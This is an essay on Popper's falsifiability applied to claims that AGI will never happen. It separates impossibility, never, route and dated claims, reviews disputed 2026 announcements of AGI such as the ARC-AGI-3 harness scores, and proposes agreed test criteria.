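# Can a claim that a technology will never happen be falsified, and how much weight should such claims about artificial general intelligence get?

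## What "it will never happen" asserts, and whether it can be falsified

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human intellectual ability. People dispute the exact definition, and they dispute even more whether such a system will ever exist. Some scholars and commentators hold that it never will. On the ordinary reading, this claim can be falsified, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Critics often call it unfalsifiable because it has no deadline, so no year will come in which the person who made it has plainly won the argument. These critics usually have a real complaint, but "unfalsifiable" is the wrong word for it.

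In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith restated a thesis they had first defended in a 2022 book, that AGI is impossible. They describe the claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI as "modal and universal". It is universal because it covers every machine at every time, and modal because it concerns what can happen, not just what will. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model.

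Others think AGI already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same as a personal opinion. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and the Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reported that researchers disputed the claims. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser remarks that the term's meaning has drifted since it was used only in technical papers.

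Outright denial that AGI is possible seems to be rare among researchers, though the evidence here is one small survey. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. According to a Romanian report, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Only four people (3.9%) said that nobody can achieve it.

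A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is about as likely as not has a credence of 50% in it. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Someone who unreservedly says AGI will never happen has a credence in it of zero or very near zero. We can ask whether anything that happens could contradict that claim before asking whether such a credence could be justified, because the first question can be answered without numbers.

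### Popper's asymmetry

The standard treatment of falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to know what separates the statements of empirical science from other statements. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934), he begins from the logical form of sentences.

Popper calls "all ravens are black" a strictly universal statement because it applies to every raven at every place and time, and names no particular bird, country or year. He calls "there are white ravens" a strictly existential statement, since it means that at least one white raven exists, somewhere, at some time.

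A birdwatcher who has recorded ten thousand ravens, all of them black, has not proved that all ravens are black, because the next one may be white. A longer list would have the same problem. But a single white raven refutes the universal statement, by a deduction that logicians call modus tollens. If all ravens are black, then this raven is black. This raven is not black, so not all ravens are black.

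Finding one white raven proves the existential statement, but no number of black ravens can disprove it, because a white one may live in a valley that nobody has visited or may hatch in the next century. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns, since failing to see one here does not show that nobody could see one elsewhere. Popper holds that existential statements cannot be falsified and universal statements cannot be verified for the same reason: we cannot search the whole world, past and future, to make sure that something is absent from it.

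The two kinds of statement are negations of each other. In symbols, with R for "is a raven" and B for "is black":

not-(for every x, if Rx then Bx) = there is an x such that Rx and not-Bx

So whatever refutes the one proves the other, and observation can settle each in only one direction. Popper calls such statements "unilaterally decidable". He adds that the logic is symmetrical. The famous asymmetry arises because he chose refutability, rather than provability, as the mark of an empirical statement. He called that choice a proposal and defended it by its consequences.

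Popper observes that one can restate any law of nature as a denial that something exists. The law of the conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine", and the law that electric charge comes in units becomes "there is no electrical charge other than a multiple of the elementary charge". An observation can falsify laws in this form because they rule things out. A law that rules out more is also more informative, since more possible observations would contradict it.

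In Popper's account, a prohibition is contradicted by a basic statement, which reports that a certain thing is present at a certain place and time. An example is "There is a perpetual motion machine in this workshop today." A basic statement must meet a formal condition and a material one. Formally, it must assert that something exists or occurs in a definite region of space and time. "There is no raven here" is therefore not a basic statement, and no statement of that kind could contradict a prohibition. Materially, the thing reported must be observable, in the sense that other people, suitably placed, can test the report. Popper calls a theory falsifiable if at least one conceivable basic statement contradicts it, and he calls all the basic statements that would contradict it its potential falsifiers. None of them has to be true, so the conservation of energy is falsifiable even though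 nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* distinguishes the simple logic of falsifiability from the more complicated practice of falsification. Instruments fail, observers make mistakes, and Popper allowed that scientists rarely drop a theory over one conflicting report. Testing has to stop at some point, so investigators agree to accept a basic statement for the time being. Popper compared this to a jury's verdict, which follows rules, settles the matter for practical purposes and remains open to appeal.

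### "Never", "some day" and "by 2035"

The claim that no machine will ever be an AGI is falsifiable in Popper's sense. Like the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, it rules out a kind of thing at every place and time. The statement "the system running in this building on 3 March 2031 is an AGI" would contradict it if true, as would countless others like it. Waiting cannot prove the claim, because the wait could go on forever. Some people call it untestable for that reason, but a claim can be falsifiable without being provable.

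The arrival of an AGI would prove the negation, "AGI will exist some day," but no observation could contradict it, because there is always a later year. Taken alone, it is like "There are white ravens," a kind of statement that Popper classed as non-empirical. Logically, then, the denier of AGI makes the falsifiable claim, which tends to surprise people because the believer generally looks scientific and the denier dogmatic.

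Little follows from that. The same event settles both sentences, so arguing over which one is scientific doesn't help anybody decide which is true. Popper's verdict also applies only to an existential statement that stands alone. His example is "An element with atomic number 72 exists." By his account, every attempt to find this element, now called hafnium, failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which told chemists what to look for. Similarly, the claim that AGI will come some day can't be falsified by itself, but somebody who makes it can add falsifiable predictions about which systems will show which abilities after how much further work.

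Putting in a date changes the form of the claim altogether. "There will be an AGI by the end of 2035" refers to a bounded stretch of time, and so does its denial. Popper separates strict universality from what he calls numerical universality, where a statement covers a finite class whose members one could in principle go through one by one. "No machine built before 2036 is an AGI" is of this second kind. Somebody with enough time and access could check every machine on the list. The dated claim can therefore come out true or false by observation, and on 1 January 2036 at the latest, provided that the parties have agreed on what they are looking for. (The same repair works elsewhere. "Every human being dies" survives the sight of a man aged 130, who may die next year. "Every human being dies before the age of 150" does not leave that way out.)

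If AGI will never exist, then it will not exist by 2035, so an AGI in 2030 would falsify both claims. If 2035 passes without one, the person who said "not by 2035" is right, but the person who said "never" could still be proved wrong later. Similarly, "by 2035" implies "some day", but the failure of the dated forecast does not refute the undated one. A believer can see one dated forecast after another fail and still believe, without any error of logic, that AGI will exist some day.

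Popper would have come close to saying that ten years without AGI count for nothing in favour of "never". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that evidence can give grounds for thinking a theory true, or even likely to be true; a theory that has survived severe tests is merely the one to keep for now. Few people who assign probabilities to claims accept so strict a view. For them, a long run of failures may make "never" more probable, by an amount that depends on how likely success was in those years if AGI is possible. Popper's logic sorts claims by what could contradict them and gives no way to work out that amount, so it isn't enough for a reader who has to decide how much to rely on a claim.

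### Five claims that sound alike

People use "AGI will never happen" to make at least five different claims. They need different evidence, and some can be settled much sooner than others.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would confirm it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI cannot exist (impossibility claim) | An AGI, or a sound demonstration that one is possible | A proof from premises that are themselves well tested | Either way, on whatever day the machine, the demonstration or the proof appears |
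| AGI will not ever exist (never-claim) | An AGI, and nothing less | A proof of the impossibility claim; otherwise only a survey of all future time | Refutation could come on any day; confirmation by observation never comes |
| AGI will not come by this method (route claim) | An AGI that somebody built by this method | A proof that the method has a ceiling below AGI, or failure at a limit fixed in advance | Refutation could come on any day; confirmation only with the proof or at the limit |
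| AGI will not come by this date | An AGI on or before the date | No AGI by the end of that date | At the latest, the day after the date |
| The term "AGI" means nothing | A definition and a test with which independent judges reach the same verdicts | A demonstration that no such definition is available; repeated failure to agree is weaker evidence | Possibly now, since the question does not wait for any machine |

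The first four claims run from strongest to weakest. If AGI cannot exist, it will never exist, and if it will never exist, it will not come by any given method or by any given date. The reverse implications do not hold, so evidence for a weaker claim gives little support to the stronger ones. Many loose arguments ignore this. For example, someone shows that language models make a certain kind of mistake, which bears on one method, and the audience concludes that AGI is impossible.

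In Playtech's survey report, 52.4% of the researchers said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental discovery. This is roughly a route claim, that present methods will not produce AGI. About thirteen times as many people held this view as said that AGI is out of reach altogether. A journalist who called this group "skeptics" and wrote that they think AGI will never happen would have misreported nearly all of them.

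Route claims are hard to judge because the boundaries of a method are unclear. Suppose a researcher says that scaling up language models will not produce AGI, and a successful system later combines a language model with a search procedure and many other parts. He can credit the other parts, his opponents can credit the language model, and his original claim is too vague to settle the dispute. An AGI built in a quite different way would not prove him right either, since scaling up language models might also work. A route claim is much easier to judge if it is limited to, for example, a specific design with a specific amount of computing power.

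Landgrebe and Smith discuss an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 programming problems that a strong model kept failing, taken from a widely used test of software skills, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. They think such results badly weaken the case that machines already have general abilities, but they also write that it would be a mistake to treat the flaws as support for their own thesis. A faulty test does not show that the ability it was meant to measure is absent, still less that it is impossible.

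Unlike the others, the last row of the table is a claim about a word. If "AGI" has no meaning, then "AGI will never exist" has no meaning either, so somebody who holds the first view cannot also hold the second as a prediction. People usually mean something milder, which *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) states formally. It defines AGI as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), in which a system A is general only relative to a set of tasks T, a distribution μ that fixes how often each kind of task comes up, a standard of performance Π and a limit on resources B. On this definition, a claim about AGI that leaves out the distribution is "formally ill-posed". It is incomplete in the same way as "the house is to the left", which does not specify what the house is to the left of. The paper allows that claims of progress remain meaningful within specified limits. The objection applies equally to "it has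 arrived" and "it never will" when the speaker has not said which tasks count.

Huang's announcement, for instance, has the form Popper required of a potential falsifier, since it reports that a certain thing is present in a certain system at a certain time. If others could test it and it passed, Landgrebe and Smith's claim would be refuted. But the announcement doesn't meet Popper's second condition, because without a stated test other people have no way to check it. At present, then, it contradicts the never-claim but cannot falsify it.

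### Why refuting "cannot" leaves "will not" standing

Finding a false premise in an argument that AGI is impossible does not refute the conclusion, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Showing that nothing in nature rules out AGI would refute the claim that AGI cannot exist, but the claim that it will never exist could still be true.

Philosophers of science have a stock pair of examples to distinguish what will never happen from what cannot happen. Probably no solid sphere of gold a mile across exists anywhere, or ever will. Physics allows one, but nobody has a reason to collect that much gold, and it seems unlikely to form naturally. A solid sphere of uranium-235 a mile across will never exist either, but in this case physics rules it out, because a far smaller lump would start a runaway chain reaction and blow itself apart.

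AGI, like the gold sphere, could be possible and still never be built. It might cost more than anyone will pay. Governments might ban the work and keep the ban in force, or a war might destroy the chip industry. Firms might lose interest if a collection of narrower systems earns as much money with less trouble. None of these is a prediction, and some look unlikely given how much companies now spend on AI. Someone who says "never" for reasons like these needs evidence about budgets, politics and human motives more than theorems about what machines can compute.

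So one should ask a denier which of the two he means. The answer may not be simple, because "cannot" can mean impossible in principle or only in practice. Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible in their opening summary. They later explain that they do not consider the workings of a complex system such as the brain uncomputable if its equations and starting conditions are known, but they claim that nobody can obtain these. In their discussion, they add that it might be possible to simulate a brain in principle while the necessary models stay out of reach in practice.

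This "cannot" is weaker than the one that forbids the uranium sphere, and it has to be refuted differently. A proof that a sufficiently powerful computer could imitate a brain would refute the claim that physics rules out AGI, but it would not refute Landgrebe and Smith, as they point out themselves. Refuting them would require obtaining the models or building an AGI without them. The first would take far more than a proof on paper, and the second is the very event they say cannot happen. In practice, then, their impossibility claim can be refuted in nearly the same way as a plain claim that AGI will never happen, although their reasons can be criticized at any time.

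If an AGI appears, it will refute both the claim that AGI cannot happen and the claim that it will not, but if none ever does, no observation will show whether AGI was impossible or was possible and never happened.

### What people mean by "unfalsifiable"

The word covers three complaints, and a never-claim may be guilty of any of them without the others.

Sometimes the critic means that no observation could refute the claim, which is Popper's sense of "unfalsifiable". As argued above, this complaint fits a bare "some day" but not "never", so long as the speaker uses "AGI" for something that people could recognize if they met it. But a speaker can also make "never" irrefutable by the way he defines the word. Popper discusses a view on which the melting point of lead is part of its definition, so that a metal exactly like lead except for its melting point would not be lead. Nobody could then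 refute the statement that lead melts at about 335°C. Popper replied that the scientific statement concerns an element with a certain atomic structure, atomic number 82, whatever name one gives it. Similarly, if "intelligence" means by definition something that only living creatures have, then "no machine will ever be intelligent" cannot be refuted, and it tells us nothing about what machines will do. To make a claim about the world, the denier has to describe the abilities in question without mentioning who or what has them.

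A claim that is unfalsifiable in this sense can still be true and useful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Popper allowed such claims useful roles in science and philosophy, and he never said they were meaningless, although many people have thought he did. He also thought a theory could start out untestable and become testable later, as Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy did.

The second complaint is that the refutation may come too late to be useful. Only an AGI would refute a bare "never", so a ministry that plans its schools on the assumption that AGI will not come would learn of its mistake when it already needed a different plan. The claim is still falsifiable in Popper's sense, which requires that a refuting observation be possible, not that it come early enough to help. For anyone who has to act, this is probably the most serious of the three complaints.

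The claim "There is no perpetual motion machine" has support that a bare "it will never happen" lacks. It too would be a thin claim if only a working machine could refute it. But it is part of a theory about energy that also rules out countless small discrepancies, and physicists and engineers encounter those limits every day. Any careful measurement of heat and work could in principle have shown that energy is not conserved. Physicists could therefore have learned that they were wrong without waiting for an inventor to succeed, and every test the theory has passed also supports the claim that the machine is impossible.

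A never-claim can gain support in the same way if it follows from a theory with other consequences that we can check sooner. Landgrebe and Smith's claim does, at least in outline. They expect machines to fail on sequences that their training material did not contain, and they expect this to show in tests that developers cannot tune for because the test material is held back from training and continually renewed. This prediction could turn out wrong within a year or two. If it did, the never-claim could still be true, because a machine might cope with unfamiliar material and fall short of AGI in other ways. But one of the reasons for believing the claim would be gone, and a reasonable person would become less confident in it without waiting for AGI to be built.

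Another complaint is that the person making the claim will not accept any refutation. This is a complaint about conduct, which can't be detected from the wording of the claim. Popper conceded that evading refutation is always logically possible. A theory's defender can add an assumption to explain the awkward result, change a definition, question the experimenter's honesty or skill, or question the theorist's competence. Popper concluded that being empirical is partly a matter of method, which means deciding in advance not to rescue one's theory in these ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his practical version of the rule, that people should lay down the criteria of refutation beforehand and agree which observations would meet them.

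But not every objection to a test result is an evasion. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found Uranus straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune. The extra assumption was a good one because it gave observers a place to look and could have been wrong. Popper contrasted this case with Marxism, whose defenders, in his view, explained their failed predictions in ways that predicted nothing new.

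The same test applies to excuses that a denier of AGI might offer. Suppose a machine does well on an exam that he had said no machine would pass. He might reply, "The questions had leaked into its training material." That is a good reply if he agrees to let a new set of questions settle the matter, and it has often turned out to be true. If he replies, "That was never what I meant by intelligence," he is changing his definition. Popper permits such changes, provided everyone treats the result as a new claim that has yet to earn any credit and does not inherit the old claim's record.

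Landgrebe and Smith leave some doubt about whether their claim can be falsified. They ask whether anyone can design evaluation methods that detect reliable performance under changing conditions without becoming targets for developers to optimize against, and they say they are confident the answer is no. Yet they also expect tests that resist optimization to support their view. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if no such test is possible, nobody could establish by testing that a machine had succeeded, and any good result could be dismissed as developers teaching to the test. They may well have an answer, for instance that many years of success in ordinary work would persuade them where no test could, but they do not say so.

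The same test applies to people who predict that AGI will arrive. Someone who has said for twenty years that AGI is five years away, and who explains each delay by an obstacle they hadn't mentioned before, is protecting the prediction from refutation, as Popper said Marxists did with theirs. So is someone who calls a new product AGI without having said, before its release, what a system would have to do to qualify.

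## Fixing in advance what would count as AGI

If people can choose a definition of "AGI" after seeing each result, neither side can lose the argument. Deniers can pick a definition that no machine has met yet, and believers can pick one that some machine has met. By September 2026, definitions of both kinds were in circulation. The claim "no machine will ever be an AGI" is still falsifiable in form, but in practice only a machine that met every definition at once could refute it.

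Some meanings of "AGI" have no test. Mondaq's *Special Edition*, a newsletter for business leaders, separates four things that people call AGI: reasoning, acting in the world to produce results, having an inner life, and social and moral behaviour. It counts reasoning as achieved and offers no direct test for inner experience. A denier who moves from "no machine will reason as well as people do" to "no machine will have an inner life" has adopted a claim that no exam result or working product could contradict.

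### Popper's jury

Popper argued that investigators have to decide to accept a basic statement, because observation alone cannot end a dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that without such a decision the test "will have led nowhere". He wrote that what people see may move them to accept the statement, but cannot justify it any more than thumping the table could.

In Popper's comparison with a jury, the jurors follow a procedure that the law set before the trial and agree on a statement of fact, such as that the accused was in the house that night. They decide whether somebody committed burglary, using a definition of burglary that the law has already fixed. If they could choose the definition after hearing the evidence, we would learn nothing about the accused from their verdict. In the debate over AGI in September 2026, the people arguing had plenty of evidence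 but had not agreed on what would count as AGI or who would decide whether it had been achieved.

In *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper extends his rule about changed definitions to words such as "movement", which have no explicit definition and get their meaning from usage. He forbids "surreptitious alterations of usage" for these words. Most people also use "AGI" without a written definition, so a speaker can change what he means by it, perhaps without noticing.

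In the same chapter, Popper counts a theory as refuted only when others can reproduce the effect that contradicts it, and he lets investigators attribute a single unrepeatable measurement to error. One impressive demonstration would therefore not falsify the claim that AGI will never happen, but a performance that independent testers could reproduce repeatedly would. The denier could then answer it only with a counter-experiment, not by doubting the testers' competence.

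### Claims of arrival in autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Months earlier, R&D World had quoted him saying he was "basically 70 to 80% there". Without a definition, nobody can say what the missing 20 to 30% was or whether Astra supplied it.

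Huang's post of 6 September was his second announcement of the year that AGI had arrived. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’*, covered the first, in March, and noted that no one could agree on what AGI meant. R&D World reports that Huang's standard in March was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he saw zero chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia. In August, according to TechSpot, he called AGI a senseless milestone. His September post gave no such standard and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day.

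Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

There was some evidence, although Huang did not cite it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. On the day Astra was released, ARC Prize, which makes the test, gave it two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model was the same both times, but it ran with a different harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use.

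ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. The choice of harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

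ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and it had already warned at the test's launch that a top score would not be proof. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve them in the standard harness. By ARC Prize's standards, then, a full score in that harness is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, so neither of Astra's scores could have refuted a claim that AGI will never happen.

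The same argument has since moved on to superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the human level. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and presented no specific evidence. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that robots cannot do what an eight-year-old can.

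Musk was thinking of a task that almost no human can do and LeCun of tasks that almost everyone can, so both may be right about the machines. LeCun's examples are easy to observe, but he did not say that he would concede if cars and robots managed them. People in these arguments often list things that machines still cannot do. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives such a list from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who expects AGI by 2028 or 2029 and thinks that machines still lack continuous learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning. These lists give reasons to deny that AGI exists today, but a claim that it will never exist can be refuted only if the person making it names a set of abilities that would be enough to count as AGI.

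*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, One Useful Thing's review of a newer Anthropic model, rightly defined AGI before testing the model. Its definition was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, and it listed what this leaves out, including physical work and most actual jobs. After describing trials on hard tasks, it concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, because it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks. One user's trials are weak evidence, but the definition lets readers know what the verdict means.

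### Correcting a test and shifting a standard

In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low scores to the official harness. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI's own harness retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations.

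OpenAI clearly had an interest in this conclusion, but others could check it. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a move ago, so it is reasonable to test what a model can do when it also keeps its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize had a good reason for its rule too, because a shared interface lets it compare models from different companies. ARC Prize has kept the standard test and will report results from both harnesses, clearly labelled.

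To correct a test, somebody should generally name a fault that others can confirm. The testers should then apply the repair to every system they compare and keep the old results on record. Whoever asked for the repair must also accept the new result, which people who are shifting a standard tend not to promise to do.

News reports after the launch often set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol. Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, so only Astra had the benefit of the repair. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large jump. The Next Web admitted making this mistake in its own launch coverage. It also cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post after publication. The stated hallucination rate for Astra (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Vincent Sunn Chen of the firm Snorkel AI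 told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to say what they changed, a requirement much like Popper's ban on surreptitious alterations.

ARC Prize also acknowledged a mistake. Before launching the test, it expected machines to need far more moves than people, even in games the machines could solve. In the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported this as a milestone and did not redefine "efficiency".

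Skeptics can raise the bar after a result, and Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of doing so. It says he helped develop one definition of AGI and then turned to a harder list of ten tasks, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. But the list is older than Astra, which weakens the charge. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* had already set out a public bet on it between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if a panel judges that AI systems can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if they cannot. *2025 in AI predictions* shows that Marcus was already making forecasts about these tasks in 2025. Still, someone who has endorsed two standards can pick the convenient one afterwards unless he has said which one defines "AGI".

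Marcus raises a further objection with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, differ from flexibility in the real world, and that such flexibility was always central to the idea of AGI. If they are right about the history, they are keeping to an old standard. But "flexibility in the real world" is no easier to judge than "AGI" until someone specifies which performances would show it.

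Believers can lower the bar just as easily, as Huang did with his billion-dollar app. Forrester does it too when it announces that AGI is here. It published its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before Astra, so it could not have fitted them to the result. But its first stage, "competent AGI", covers a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision. Few deniers have said that such a system would never exist, so its arrival does not refute them.

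### What different definitions would accept as a refutation

Someone who claims AGI will never happen can fix the term's meaning by choosing one of several published definitions. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes two from OpenAI. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its leaked agreement with Microsoft defines it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

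*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Marcus and colleagues, compares a machine with a well-educated adult on cognitive tests covering ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision. For its question about the "first general AI system", the forecasting site Metaculus requires a single system to perform four specific feats. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, relies on human judgment. Its question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, given a demanding description of it.

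| Definition | What would refute "never" | Who decides | Where people could still quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people | Nobody named | Whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages, and in which year's economy |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's profit test | A system able to generate $100 billion in profit | Accountants, largely | A narrow product could pass, and an AGI that its makers gave away could fail |
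| Hendrycks and colleagues | A system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Whoever runs the tests | Whether outside software that makes up for a missing ability should count |
| Metaculus | One system that passes a long adversarial conversation test, assembles a complicated model car, and does well on set knowledge and programming tests | The site's staff, by published rules | Whether four feats show generality |
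| Forecasting Research Institute | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, described as outdoing nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | The panel | Whether the panel's members, or their idea of AGI, change over the decades |

The same machine could count as AGI under some of these definitions and not others. A system that runs entirely in a data centre could pass the cognitive battery but fail Metaculus's test because it has no hands to assemble the model car. Another system could pass that whole test and still be a poor employee. So "AGI will never exist" is at least five claims, one for each row, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

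The Forecasting Research Institute's rule is the closest to Popper's jury. It handles loopholes well, because experts can refuse to count a machine that meets the letter of a description by a trick. But forecasters have to predict how the jurors will judge as well as what the machines will do. Metaculus's tests are so specific that a verdict should be easy to reach, but by then people may no longer care about it.

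### Is the term too vague to predict about?

Hanna and Bender call AGI a vague signifier, and would say that the table proves it. They argue that its definitions mostly suit the financial arrangements of those trying to build it, or a set of fringe ideologies. They also note that Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no pithy one-sentence definition. Monroe (2026), in *The AGI Inquisition*, calls AGI a marketing term. LeCun objects to the word "general", arguing that human intelligence is also specialised.

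Much of this is true, and it counts against anyone who predicts "AGI by 2030" or "AGI never" without defining AGI. But the profit test, which Hanna and Bender themselves call much more well-defined, shows that people can give the term a precise meaning when money depends on it. The AGI Society lists more than a dozen proposed tests of general intelligence and says that none is generally accepted, so the problem is that there are too many definitions. If a company gains from the vagueness, that is a good reason to distrust its announcements, but it doesn't affect what machines will be able to do.

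A forecast can be precise even when the usual word for its subject is vague. "Severe storm" is vague, but an insurer can write a policy that pays out if the wind at a named weather station exceeds 150 km/h. Similarly, a forecast about AGI can list observable abilities instead of using the term. Musk had predicted that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by 2025. The reviewer in *2025 in AI predictions* could only call this mostly false, adding that the unevenness of AI's abilities made it hard to evaluate. The programmer Victor Taelin had predicted that his company's system would be AGI by the end of 2025, and had defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) as competently as he could. Hardly anyone else would call that AGI, but the definition was specific enough for the reviewer to mark the prediction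 false without a caveat.

Any list of abilities that replaces the term "AGI" leaves out something that somebody meant by it, and a machine could have every listed ability and still disappoint. Hanna and Bender could fairly say that the original question remains unanswered. This matters little for most practical purposes. A ministry planning its schools, for example, needs to know which kinds of work machines will do, whatever people call the machines.

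### Criteria for one never-claim

For the claim "No AI system will ever match human professionals across the range of intellectual work that people do at a computer," a denier and a believer could agree to criteria like the following. The numbers are starting points that the two would have to negotiate.

- Abilities: A public lottery draws 50 occupations from an official list of those that people practise mainly at a computer. Members of each occupation write four new assignments, which would take a professional between a day and a month. At least one of the four depends on something that the system has to learn during the work. The system passes in an occupation if, on three of the four, it does at least as well as the median of five paid professionals. It has to pass in 45 of the 50.
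- Test conditions: The entrant is a single system. Its developer may add any memory, tools and other software, but submits the whole assembly before the lottery and cannot alter it afterwards. Nobody helps it during the work. Each assignment may cost at most ten times a professional's fee. Within a year, a different organisation repeats the test with a new lottery, and the system has to pass again.
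- Judge: Each side names three members of a panel, and those six choose three more. Graders from each occupation mark the work without knowing who or what produced it. The panel decides by six votes out of nine whether the testers kept to the rules, and it publishes its reasons. For a year afterwards, either side may appeal on the ground of leaked assignments, hidden human help or faulty marking. A successful appeal leads to a new test.
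- Date: Developers may enter systems every year from 2027. The two sides also agree on a dated version of the claim, "not by 31 December 2035", and settle it by the same rules.

The rule about submitting the whole assembly deals with the problem that ARC Prize's two scores exposed. Developers may build any harness they like, but a pass is then credited to the model and harness together, not to the model alone. The rule about a single system answers a point the AGI Society made. Without that rule, a company could add up the best feats of several systems and claim them all for one. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and said that a different, more capable internal model had produced it.

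A believer may object that the test asks for more than human-level ability, since no human could pass in 45 occupations, and may propose comparing the system with educated adults who get the same few weeks to learn each job. A denier who agrees with LeCun that driving and handling objects are the real test should add them to the criteria before he signs. If he wants to add understanding or an inner life, he has to tell the panel how to detect it. Under the current criteria, neither Astra's 99.9% nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as a pass.

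## Checking an argument that AGI is impossible

Once a denier has said what would count as AGI, we can examine his reasons for thinking that no machine will ever qualify. If he has an argument that AGI is impossible, people can check it now, without waiting for a machine. Four questions find most of the faults:

1. What kind of barrier does the argument allege: logical, physical, computational or practical?
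2. Which premise carries the weight?
3. Does the argument also rule out something that already exists?
4. If it is sound, does it close every route to AGI or only one?

A barrier is logical if AGI would involve a contradiction, as a largest prime number would. It is physical if AGI would violate a law of nature, such as the conservation of energy. A computational barrier means that no program could do the work, or that every program would need far too much time or data. A practical barrier means that AGI is possible but people can't get something it requires, such as certain measurements. A reply has to address the kind of barrier the argument claims. For example, a faster chip wouldn't remove a contradiction, and a proof that physics permits AGI wouldn't supply missing data.

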